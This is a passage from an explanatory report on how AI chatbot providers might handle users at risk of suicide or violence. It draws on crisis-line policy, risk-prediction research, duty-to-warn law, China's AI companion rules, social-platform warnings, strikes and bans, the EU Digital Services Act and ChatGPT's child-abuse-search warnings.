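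The policy's stricter rules apply when risk is imminent, meaning the counsellor believes the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless somebody intervenes. The counsellor first tries to get the person to help keep themselves safe, for example by agreeing to let a friend come over or to go to a hospital themselves. Some areas have mobile crisis teams that can visit instead of the police, and centres must look for such alternatives in advance.

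If the person remains unwilling or unable to act, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without consent. The policy therefore favours gentler options while any remain, but a caller's refusal does not rule out intervention to save their life.

Counsellors can reach a supervisor at any hour, and ideally get a supervisor's approval before sending emergency services. A supervisor reviews every dispatch afterwards, preferably within 72 hours, and the centre has to confirm that the emergency services reached the person. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) also tells staff to document how they tried to collaborate with the person before any involuntary step. An AI provider could adopt all these checks for its own alerts and police referrals.

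### How often counsellors send someone

According to 988 Lifeline, fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), by the service's research director, gives more detailed figures that mostly support this. Two groups of centres that reported data between June 2019 and September 2023 together sent emergency services on about 58,000 of 3.1 million calls, or 1.9%.

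About 46% of those dispatches were voluntary and 41% were involuntary. In the other 13%, responders could not find the person, and there is no record of whether the person had consented. Voluntary dispatches make up "over half" only if these cases are left out. Fewer than 1 call in 100 led to a recorded involuntary dispatch.

The averages hide large differences between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between their callers may explain some of this 17-fold gap, but probably not all of it, so a caller's chance of a police visit seems to have depended partly on who answered the call.

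Crisis centres have also done too little. Drapeau describes a study in which researchers listened to calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 with a suicide attempt in progress. The centres sent help in only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor started no rescue. The Lifeline wrote its rules for imminent risk in response to these failures. In a 2012 study, emergency services went out in about 77% of such cases.

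Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that crisis lines should stop intervening without consent. One reason to take this seriously is that fear that police will come may keep people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, many times the share of calls on which it happens. But ending all involuntary dispatch would also rule out sending help to someone who is losing consciousness and can no longer consent. The case against intervening without consent is much stronger when no attempt has begun and the counsellor is estimating what the caller might do.

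The 988 hotline as a whole appears to help. In its first two and a half years, there were nearly 4,400 fewer suicides among American teenagers and young adults than projected, according to research reported by Shastri (2026) in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. This comparison can't separate the hotline's effect from other changes in those years, or show which part of its work made the difference.

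### Why a risk score is a poor guide

Predicting what a suicidal person will do is very hard. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and the average follow-up was nearly ten years, so they can't show whether a skilled counsellor can recognise that a caller is in danger within the next hour.

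There is reason to doubt that too. Suicidal risk can change from minute to minute, and Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who wrote that the word "imminence" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. In one of the studies collected in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, most scales did no better than the clinician's own rating or the patient's, and some did considerably worse.

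Low risk scores can be as harmful as high ones. A British inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019, which the University of Nottingham cites, looked at people who had seen mental health services in the week before they died. Services had classed 80% of them as low risk. A service therefore can't safely ignore people in the low-risk group. The figure doesn't prove that staff were careless, because a very large group can account for most of the deaths even if each member's risk is small.

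*Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts the positive predictive value of suicide risk tools below 5%, meaning that fewer than 5 in 100 people whom a tool flags go on to the outcome it predicts. The letter's conclusion that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time overstates the problem, since a tool may be right about nearly everybody it does not flag. Still, more than 95 in 100 flags are false positives, which a service can accept if a flag prompts a friendly phone call but not if it sends the police.

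Some researchers think NICE went too far. They point to shortcomings in its review of the evidence and expect better prediction tools to improve care. That may happen, and the guideline does not prove that no tool can ever work.

### Asking what the person needs

NICE recommends assessing the person's needs and how to keep them safe, now and later, instead of giving them a score. Staff ask what led to the crisis, what is going on at home and at work, and what has helped before, and use the answers to decide what help to offer. A man about to lose his flat, for example, needs someone to deal with the landlord, however he would score on a scale.

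Clinicians often follow this with a safety plan, a short list they write with the person. It covers the person's warning signs, things they can do alone to get through a bad hour, places and people that offer distraction, people they can ask for help, professional services, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, studied 1,640 patients at emergency departments for US veterans. Those who got a safety plan and follow-up calls had about 45% fewer episodes of suicidal behaviour over six months than patients at comparison hospitals. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

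American emergency departments that use the Columbia levels to decide who sees a specialist are doing something close to what NICE advises against. The questions are less controversial. Knowing that somebody has a plan for tonight is useful because it tells the listener what to talk about next, even if a scale is bad at forecasting the next ten years. A chatbot provider can also use the answers to choose its next question or offer, but it should be much more reluctant to use a score to decide whether to contact the police.

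### When the stronger step does harm

Sending emergency services to a suicidal person can lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Americans have about 1.2 million involuntary stays a year. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, July 2025) tested whether these stays prevent people from harming themselves or others, as intended.

Simply comparing people who were and weren't hospitalised would mislead, because the hospitalised group is usually in a worse state to begin with. The researchers used a feature of the system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Which physician evaluates a person there is close to random, and some physicians order hospitalisation more readily than others. Two very similar people can therefore end up in different places because of who was on duty. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

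effect of hospitalisation = (difference in outcome rates between strict and lenient physicians' patients) ÷ (difference in hospitalisation rates)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict physicians hospitalise 80 of every 100 people they see and lenient ones hospitalise 60. If 5 of every 100 people the strict physicians see later face a violent crime charge, compared with 4 of every 100 for the lenient physicians, there is one extra charge for 20 extra hospitalisations. The estimated effect of hospitalisation is a 5 percentage point increase in the risk of a charge for those 20 people.

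The estimate applies only to people whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would not. They make up about 40% of those hospitalised, according to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*. The estimate doesn't cover people so ill that every physician would hospitalise them. The study used evaluations of people aged 18 to 64 from June 2014 to the end of 2023.

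For the people in between, hospitalisation more than doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, and nearly doubled the probability of a violent crime charge. Emanuel and colleagues found evidence that hospitalisation disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may be part of the reason. For example, someone who misses two weeks of shifts can lose their job and still be in crisis when they leave hospital.

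The method assumes that strict and lenient physicians affect their patients only through this one decision. If strict physicians also prescribe differently, the estimate mixes the two effects. Some of the overdoses were presumably accidents, a criminal charge is not the same as a violent act, and the study covers only one county. Still, the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2025) did not dispute the findings, and acknowledged that the current system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend". The county had helped to produce the findings, since Welle is its chief data scientist.

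The figures for hospital stays don't carry over to bans or alerts to a friend. But the uncertain cases resemble the users a provider's reviewers argue about, who are neither obviously safe nor obviously in danger. In Allegheny County, hospitalization seems to have made things worse in such cases, although people tend to assume that the more forceful option is the cautious one.

### Letters, postcards, calls and texts

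Keeping in touch is about the least forceful thing a service can do after a crisis. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) studied 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal state and then refused further treatment. They sent some of them short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing, at least four times a year for five years. Fewer people in the group that received letters died by suicide, and the difference was significant in the first two years. It then narrowed and was gone by the fourteenth year.

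Later trials have been less consistent. *Postcards from the EDge* (Carter et al., 2005) tested sending eight postcards over a year to people in Australia who had been in hospital after harming themselves. About as many people harmed themselves again in the postcard group as in the control group, but the postcard group had roughly half as many repeat episodes. *Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm* (Beautrais et al., 2010) tested six postcards in New Zealand and found no effect after accounting for how often people had harmed themselves before.

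Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of this kind in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*. Brief contact reduced the number of repeat episodes per person. It did not significantly reduce the number of people who harmed themselves again or the number who died, though deaths are so rare that even the pooled trials could have missed a real effect.

The trial closest to what a chatbot might do is *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages* (Comtois and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers sent 11 text messages over a year to US soldiers and Marines with suicidal thoughts. The messages made no difference to the trial's two main outcomes, which included how suicidal the participants felt at the end. On a secondary measure, 9% of those who got the messages attempted suicide, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Secondary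 results are more likely to be flukes, so this difference is a reason to run another trial but doesn't establish that texts prevent attempts.

*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller et al., 2017) compared three periods at eight American hospitals, with 1,376 patients. When the hospitals only added screening for suicidal thoughts, attempts did not fall significantly. When they also added a safety plan and phone calls over the following year, patients made 30% fewer attempts than under the original care. Finding more people at risk did little until somebody followed up, so an AI provider's detection software may not be enough on its own.

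Online programmes for suicidal people need testing like any other treatment, because even well-meant support may do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care on Self-harm* (Gregory Simon and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. One group was offered an online course in coping skills with support from a coach. Over 18 months, 3.9% of that group harmed themselves, compared with 3.1% of those who received usual care alone, and the reason is unknown. Offering regular outreach from a care manager made no significant difference.

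### When the danger is to somebody else

American law on threats to others goes back to a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, decided he was rational, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

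In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they decide, or by the standards of their profession should have decided, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. This duty to protect might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and let them meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

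One lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge compares OpenAI to a therapist under this rule. The original case also shows how little a report to the police can achieve. The psychologist reported Poddar, but nobody warned the woman in danger. A chatbot provider will often be unable to warn a potential victim, because the user may call her only "my ex" or "that woman at work".

A duty like this may also lead patients to hide violent thoughts from therapists who have to report them, or lead therapists to avoid such patients. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states as they adopted such laws and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with about 5% more homicides. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so the figure is far from certain, but it suggests that more reporting doesn't necessarily reduce violence.

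In suicide triage, a few direct questions reveal a lot because people who call a crisis line often want help and have reason to answer honestly. Assessing a potential attacker takes different methods because someone planning an attack has strong reason to lie. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil et al., 2002) examined 37 attacks at American schools. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly, but in 81% of the incidents at least one other person had known what the attacker was thinking or planning.

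Many people who make threats pose no danger, and a few dangerous people never make one, so threat assessment teams gather information from parents, teachers, colleagues and records as well as from the person being assessed. They want to know what the grievance is, whether the person has moved from talking to preparing, and whether they can get a weapon. The work can take days and usually ends in a plan to manage the person rather than an arrest. The plan might include counselling, help with whatever caused the grievance, and having a relative lock up the guns.

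Cornell and colleagues (2012) tested one version in 40 schools in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*. Students who made threats at schools using the guidelines were more likely to get counselling and less likely to be sent away from school for long periods. The trial was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevented any attacks.

A provider has little beyond the transcript, so it can start a threat assessment but rarely finish one. OpenAI's newer referral criteria allow for gaps in what a user reveals, but it would also help to refer the case to a trained local threat assessment team, which can speak to the school and the family. A patrol officer may instead question the person briefly and leave because he seems rational, much as campus police released Prosenjit Poddar in 1969 before he killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

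### What a chatbot can and can't copy

A chatbot can ask the Columbia questions at least as consistently as a tired counsellor, but it has more trouble responding to silence. When a caller stops talking, a counsellor can stay on the line, ask again and treat the silence as a warning. A chatbot normally writes only after the user does, so if someone sends a frightening message and then leaves, nothing more happens unless the provider has built a separate system to detect the silence.

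Handing over a conversation is also harder for a chatbot than for a counsellor. A counsellor who needs help can bring a supervisor into the decision within minutes. A chatbot that gives out a helpline number leaves the user to make the call and explain everything again to a stranger, and some people feel rejected by such a message. If the user agrees, the provider could connect them to a counsellor in the same window and pass on a short summary that the user has read. This would require many more counsellors and funding to pay them.

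Follow-up is the easiest practice to copy. In the earlier example, a woman wrote on Monday that she saw no future and asked on Tuesday about a home for her cat. A crisis worker could have asked her on Monday whether it would be all right to call the next day. A chatbot could ask whether it would be all right to message her and, if she said yes, do so on Tuesday morning. Because she had agreed to it, the message would intrude less than a hidden note about her state of mind. Given the mixed results for texts and the bad result for online coping skills, a provider should introduce follow-up as a trial with a comparison group and count the outcomes.

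Some of 988's rules should not apply to chatbots. People who contact a crisis line know what it is for, so it is reasonable to ask everyone about suicide. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet has not agreed to a safety assessment. The chatbot needs some sign of distress before it asks, so it will miss people whom a crisis counsellor would find.

### Must a human take over? China's draft and final rules

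China came close to requiring a handover to a human by law. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or harm themselves, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and the provider to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

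Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, call the takeover a striking and logistically complicated requirement. They also relay legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. This is a good objection to an unannounced takeover, but a much weaker one if the chatbot first asks whether the user would like to talk to a person.

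The final rules do not require a human to take over. The regulator and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026) and Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), both show the change.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force since July 2026 |
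|---|---|---|
| User is in extreme distress | Provider takes necessary measures to intervene | Service produces calming content and encourages the user to seek help |
| User is clearly about to attempt suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
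| Who must give a contact when registering | Minors and elderly users | All users, as part of the service agreement |
| What the provider's safety assessment covers | Emergency measures and human takeovers | How the provider identifies, responds to and manages users in extreme states |

A company may still use human staff, and it must employ enough people to manage content for a service of its size. But software alone could satisfy the crisis rule if it offers help and reaches the emergency contact. The fine for a violation that harms a person's life or health is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The authorities can also order a company to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

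China's AI companion rules cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants, customer service or educational tools. The largest companies responded by removing their companions. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), the chatbot apps Doubao and Qwen closed their user-made personas around the day the rules took effect, after about ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives. Smaller apps kept running, so attached users could switch to them, just as GPT-4o users could switch to other services when OpenAI retired that model.

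For users who stay, the duty to contact somebody is now the strongest part of the Chinese crisis rule. A 988 counsellor has to try to agree a plan with the caller before involving anyone against the caller's will. The Chinese rule is harsher in this respect because it has no such step, and it makes no exception for a teenager who is afraid of their registered guardian.

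## Social platforms: warnings, strikes and bans

Unlike crisis services, social media companies deal more often with people who break rules than with people who need help. Over two decades they have tried many more responses than any chatbot provider has, and researchers have measured how some of those responses change what people write, how often they come back and where they go instead.

### Three dozen responses to a broken rule

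In May 2019, a doctored video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. YouTube removed it and Twitter left it up. Facebook kept it but told people who were about to share it that fact-checkers had written about it. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the law professor Eric Goldman uses the case to argue that companies and lawmakers focus too much on whether to remove content or leave it alone. He describes about three dozen other remedies, each used by at least one service, and sorts them into five categories.

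| Category | What platforms have done | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Remove a post, cut out the offending part, put a warning in front of it, close the comments | Refusal, safe completion, a helpline banner |
| Account | Ban or suspend the user, or let them read but not post | Ban, suspension, a version with stronger protections |
| Visibility | Stop recommending a post, hide it from search, show it only to adults | Very little, because nobody else sees the chat |
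| Money | Withhold advertising income, charge a fine | Almost nothing for an ordinary user |
| Other | Teach the rules, count strikes, report the user to the police, ask for an apology | Warnings, counted violations, referral |

The visibility row does have a few entries. ChatGPT users can share a chat through a link or publish a custom version of the chatbot, and OpenAI can disable the link or keep the custom version out of its store.

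Some remedies are odd. One website removed the vowels from offensive comments, and the game League of Legends makes some offenders wait longer for a match. A more troubling one is the shadowban, which hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. A chatbot provider could do something similar by secretly giving a suspicious user worse answers. Users who didn't know about the restriction would find it hard to evade, but those who were wrongly flagged couldn't appeal. If a user already believed that hidden forces were working against them, the secret restriction would make that belief true.

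### How to choose between them

Goldman lists seven considerations for choosing a remedy: how serious the violation is, how sure the company is that it happened, whether staff can apply the remedy consistently to huge numbers of cases, whether the community can correct the problem itself, how the remedy affects other people, whether it prevents repeat offences without driving the user away, and what the user may suffer elsewhere as a result. He doesn't rank them, because the right balance differs between services.

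Goldman's point about certainty is the most useful for chatbots. A company that suspects a violation but can't prove it may use a milder remedy and wait for more facts. He compares this to a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order a judge can grant before anyone has proved the case. A chatbot provider is nearly always in this position when a user writes about violence, since it rarely knows whether the user means it.

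Giving reviewers more remedies to choose from slows them down and creates more chances to treat similar users differently. In Goldman's example, a reviewer takes a minute to assess each possible violation, and picking a remedy adds ten seconds, which raises the cost of those cases by about 17%.

Goldman also draws on the regulation scholar John Braithwaite's "pyramid of sanctions", in which a regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if that fails, and withdraws a company's licence only at the top. Braithwaite would start at the base even for a nuclear plant that flouts safety rules. Graduated enforcement follows this reasoning, but Goldman points out that it works only if the offender stays around to receive the next penalty. It doesn't work on someone who wants to do harm once and leave, or who can return under a new identity, as the Tumbler Ridge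 attacker did. There may also be no time for a second step when someone seems about to kill people, so a provider shouldn't require three warnings before calling the police.

Closing an account can harm people in ways the company may not see. Goldman notes that closing a Zoom account could in effect expel a student from an online school. A ChatGPT ban can likewise take away a tool someone uses for work because of what they wrote during one bad night. A company could avoid some of this harm by restricting only the feature where the problem occurred, as Facebook has done by barring offenders from live video for a set period.

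### Deciding which mistakes to prefer

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements continued to run. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) uses this case to show that a company has to consider both whether a rule is good in principle and what will happen when imperfect software applies it to millions of people.

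Douek argues that two principles, proportionality and probability, now govern moderation on the largest platforms. Proportionality means that a company weighs a user's freedom to speak against other interests, such as safety and privacy, and needs a stronger justification for a greater intrusion. Under probability, the company accepts that mistakes are certain at this scale and has to decide how many to accept and which kind it would rather make. During the pandemic, platforms knowingly accepted more errors than usual because they thought moderating less would be worse.

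A provider makes the same decision whenever it sets a classifier's threshold. A low threshold catches more dangerous users but also flags more harmless ones, particularly when real danger is rare, so it suits a helpline banner better than a ban.

Douek also wants companies to be much more open about their error rates and their reasons. It is fair to ask the same of AI providers, since their totals for bans and referrals don't show which kind of error they have chosen to accept.

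### Meta's strikes

Facebook's penalty system is a well-documented example of graduated enforcement. When Facebook removes a post for breaking its rules, it may put a strike on the user's account. Under the older system, the user could soon be blocked from posting for up to 30 days, which people called "Facebook jail". In February 2023 Facebook's owner, Meta, raised the number of strikes needed for most of these blocks, partly in response to its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions.

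| Strikes | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No posting for 1 day | Limits on particular features, such as posting in groups |
| 3 | No posting for 3 days | As above |
| 4 | No posting for 7 days | As above |
| 5–6 | No posting for 30 days | As above |
| 7 | No posting for 30 days | No posting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting for 30 days | No posting for 3 days |
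| 9 | No posting for 30 days | No posting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting for 30 days | No posting for 30 days |

Most strikes expired after a year. Meta kept immediate penalties, including bans, for serious violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation.

Meta justified the change with its own data, which showed that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. The company concluded that most of them had made a mistake or misunderstood a rule, and that an explanation would help them more than a block.

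The figure supports leniency but doesn't prove that explanations work. Meta gave no comparison with similar users who received a harsher penalty or none, and some of the 80% may have posted less or broken a rule without anybody noticing. The figure also suggests that people who reach a seventh strike are unusual. If everyone had the same one-in-five chance of another violation after each strike, only about 6 in 100,000 people with one strike would reach seven. Those who do are probably either determined to break the rules or repeatedly penalized because of the same error, like the thriller writer whose chats a system keeps ending.

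OpenAI's plan to suspend accounts after several ended chats resembles Meta's strike system. OpenAI could also let users see how many strikes they have and let old strikes expire, as Meta does. Expiry matters because a man who wrote violent fantasies during a divorce shouldn't still be one ended chat away from suspension three years later.

### What EU law requires before a suspension

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online services, makes part of this practice a legal duty. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson can recognize as illegal without detailed analysis. The platform must warn the user first and may suspend them only for a reasonable period.

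The platform must judge each case individually and consider at least four things:

- how many illegal items the user posted in a given time
- what share of all the user's posts they made up
- how serious they were, including their consequences
- what the user intended, where the platform can tell

The second factor protects active users. Ten illegal posts out of 20 suggest that someone uses the account mainly to break the law, while ten out of 10,000 may be carelessness. A chatbot provider that counts only flags will treat a novelist who writes all day as more dangerous than a person who opens the app once to discuss an attack.

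Platforms must also explain the policy in their terms and conditions, with examples of what they take into account and how long suspensions last. They can be stricter about serious crimes, such as those involving child sexual abuse material, so the Act does not guarantee everyone a warning.

Other articles give users rights after the decision, including when the platform suspends them for breaking its own rules. Article 17 requires the platform to give a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, though that body can't impose a binding solution.

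A statement of reasons matters even more for someone in a fragile state than for an ordinary rule-breaker. If they are suspended without explanation, they have to guess why, and some will guess that they said too much about their feelings.

### Does the Act apply to ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for minors, fundamental rights and users' physical and mental well-being, among other things. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*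 that this is the first such designation of an AI chatbot.

ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without any web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment anyway.

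Neither route makes Article 23 apply to a private chat. The article covers only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. Search engines are a separate category, and a user who confides in ChatGPT is not publishing anything. Articles 20 and 21 have the same limit. Article 17 covers all services that host users' information, so someone who loses their saved chats could argue that OpenAI must give them reasons. Custom chatbots that users publish in OpenAI's store look much more like content on a platform.

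Article 23 probably doesn't entitle a European to a warning before OpenAI suspends them over a private conversation. OpenAI already offers appeals and is free to adopt the rest of the Article 23 procedure. The risk assessment may also give it a reason to do so, since a badly designed suspension system can harm users' rights and mental health.

Written procedures still need staff to carry them out. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the form Europeans can use to report harmful ChatGPT content, using the account of an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and covered reports, not appeals, but a suspended user would have reason to worry that an appeal would also go unanswered.

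### Do warnings change what people write?

Warnings do reduce hateful language, modestly and for a short time. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler, Bonneau and colleagues looked for Twitter users who had recently used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned about 4,300 of these users to a control group or to one of several warnings. Each warning was a public tweet from an account the researchers ran. It told the user that someone they followed had been suspended, probably for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

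In a study of Twitter users, one warning reduced the share of a user's tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10% over the following week. The most effective wordings, which were polite and made the sender seem legitimate, may have reduced it by 15–20%. The effect faded within a month. The senders were strangers who had few followers and couldn't suspend anyone, so a warning from Twitter might work better. The researchers detected hateful language with a list of words, so they couldn't tell whether users had become kinder or just more careful about their wording.

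Some services warn people before they post. Twitter tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider replies that looked offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reported that prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, uses a similar reminder. Goldman reports that in early tests, one in five people who saw it edited their comment, and the company claimed that this led to 20% fewer negative comments. The two figures are the same, so Nextdoor may have counted every edit as an improvement.

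Explaining a penalty may help too. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed posts that moderators had removed from Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed. However, moderators chose when to explain and may have favoured users who were already more likely to follow the rules, which could explain part of the link.

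These studies support warning users first. If a short message changes the behaviour of even one user in ten, a provider has little reason to go straight to a suspension. But the effects are far too small to rely on when someone's life is at stake, and a warning whose effect wears off within a month offers no protection against an attack eight months later.

### What happened after Reddit closed its worst communities

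In 2015 Reddit banned several communities, including a large racist forum and r/fatpeoplehate, where members mocked overweight people. Members lost the forums but kept their accounts. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare members of these two communities with similar users elsewhere on the site.

Many more members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many of them joined other communities on the site, but hate speech in those communities did not rise significantly. Like the Twitter study, this one measured hate speech with a list of words, but changes in vocabulary alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

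The study could not show what happened to the people who left. Some went to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, so Reddit may have solved its own problem by passing it on to other sites.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two other communities to the websites they set up after Reddit restricted or banned them. These were r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men angry at women over their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities lost active users, attracted fewer newcomers and posted less. But the users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation in their writing than before. The researchers found no comparable increase among users from r/Incels.

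*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali and colleagues, 2021) found a similar drawback to suspending individual accounts. People who moved to Gab, a lightly moderated network, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them became more active and more toxic there, though their potential audience was smaller.

This trade-off may be acceptable for a social platform, since a smaller and angrier group recruits fewer people and harasses fewer strangers. It is worse if the main fear is that one member will commit murder, because one person becoming more extreme then matters more than a thousand losing interest. None of these studies measured violence, so they can't show whether the bans made an attack more or less likely.

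### Pornhub's warnings about child sexual abuse material

The closest precedent for a chatbot warning comes from the pornography site Pornhub. From March 2022, people in Britain who searched the site for terms linked to child sexual abuse got no results and instead saw a message saying that such material is illegal. In many cases, a simple chatbot called reThink also appeared and offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, built the chatbot with the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online.

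*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), by Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania, evaluated about 18 months of data. Pornhub showed the warning about 4.4 million times. In 82% of sessions with a warning, the user did not appear to search for such material again. These searches also fell significantly in Britain over the period.

Far fewer people accepted the offer of help:

| Outcome | Number | Per 100,000 warnings |
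|---|---|---|
| Requests for more information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | about 38 |
| Visits to its website from the chatbot | 490 | about 11 |
| Calls and chats with its counsellors | about 68 | about 1.5 |

These rates understate how willing people were to seek help, because one person could trigger many warnings and not every warning came with the chatbot. Some people may also have contacted the helpline later without going through Pornhub. The 68 conversations may have been very valuable if even a few kept someone from abusing a child.

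The evaluation's main weakness is that it had no randomised control group, so other events may have contributed to the fall in searches. It also couldn't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the plain warning. A user who stopped searching may have given up, learned to use different words or moved to another site, and Pornhub's records don't show which. The 82% also lacks a baseline, since some people would have stopped after a search with no results even without a warning.

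A separate experiment makes it more plausible that the warnings had some effect. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022), Prichard and colleagues set up a fake website that appeared to offer legal pornography with very young-looking adults, and randomly assigned visitors to see a warning or no warning. Warnings that the material might be illegal, or that police could trace visitors, made young men less likely to try to enter. The researchers used legal material for ethical reasons, and people who seek actual abuse images may be harder to deter.

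### OpenAI's warning and 24-hour suspension

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025) set out a policy of banning people who tried to use the company's products for child sexual exploitation. On 16 November 2026 the company announced a more gradual approach for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. Joel Scanlan, who led the Pornhub evaluation, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation were among its advisers.

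Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes the steps. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and points the person towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Further violations may lead to longer suspensions and finally to a ban or a report to the authorities.

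Uploading abuse material calls for a different response from searching for it. OpenAI has listed uploads among the egregious violations for which it bans users, and US law requires online services to report any such material they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house. That duty applies even if a service's first response to searches is gentle.

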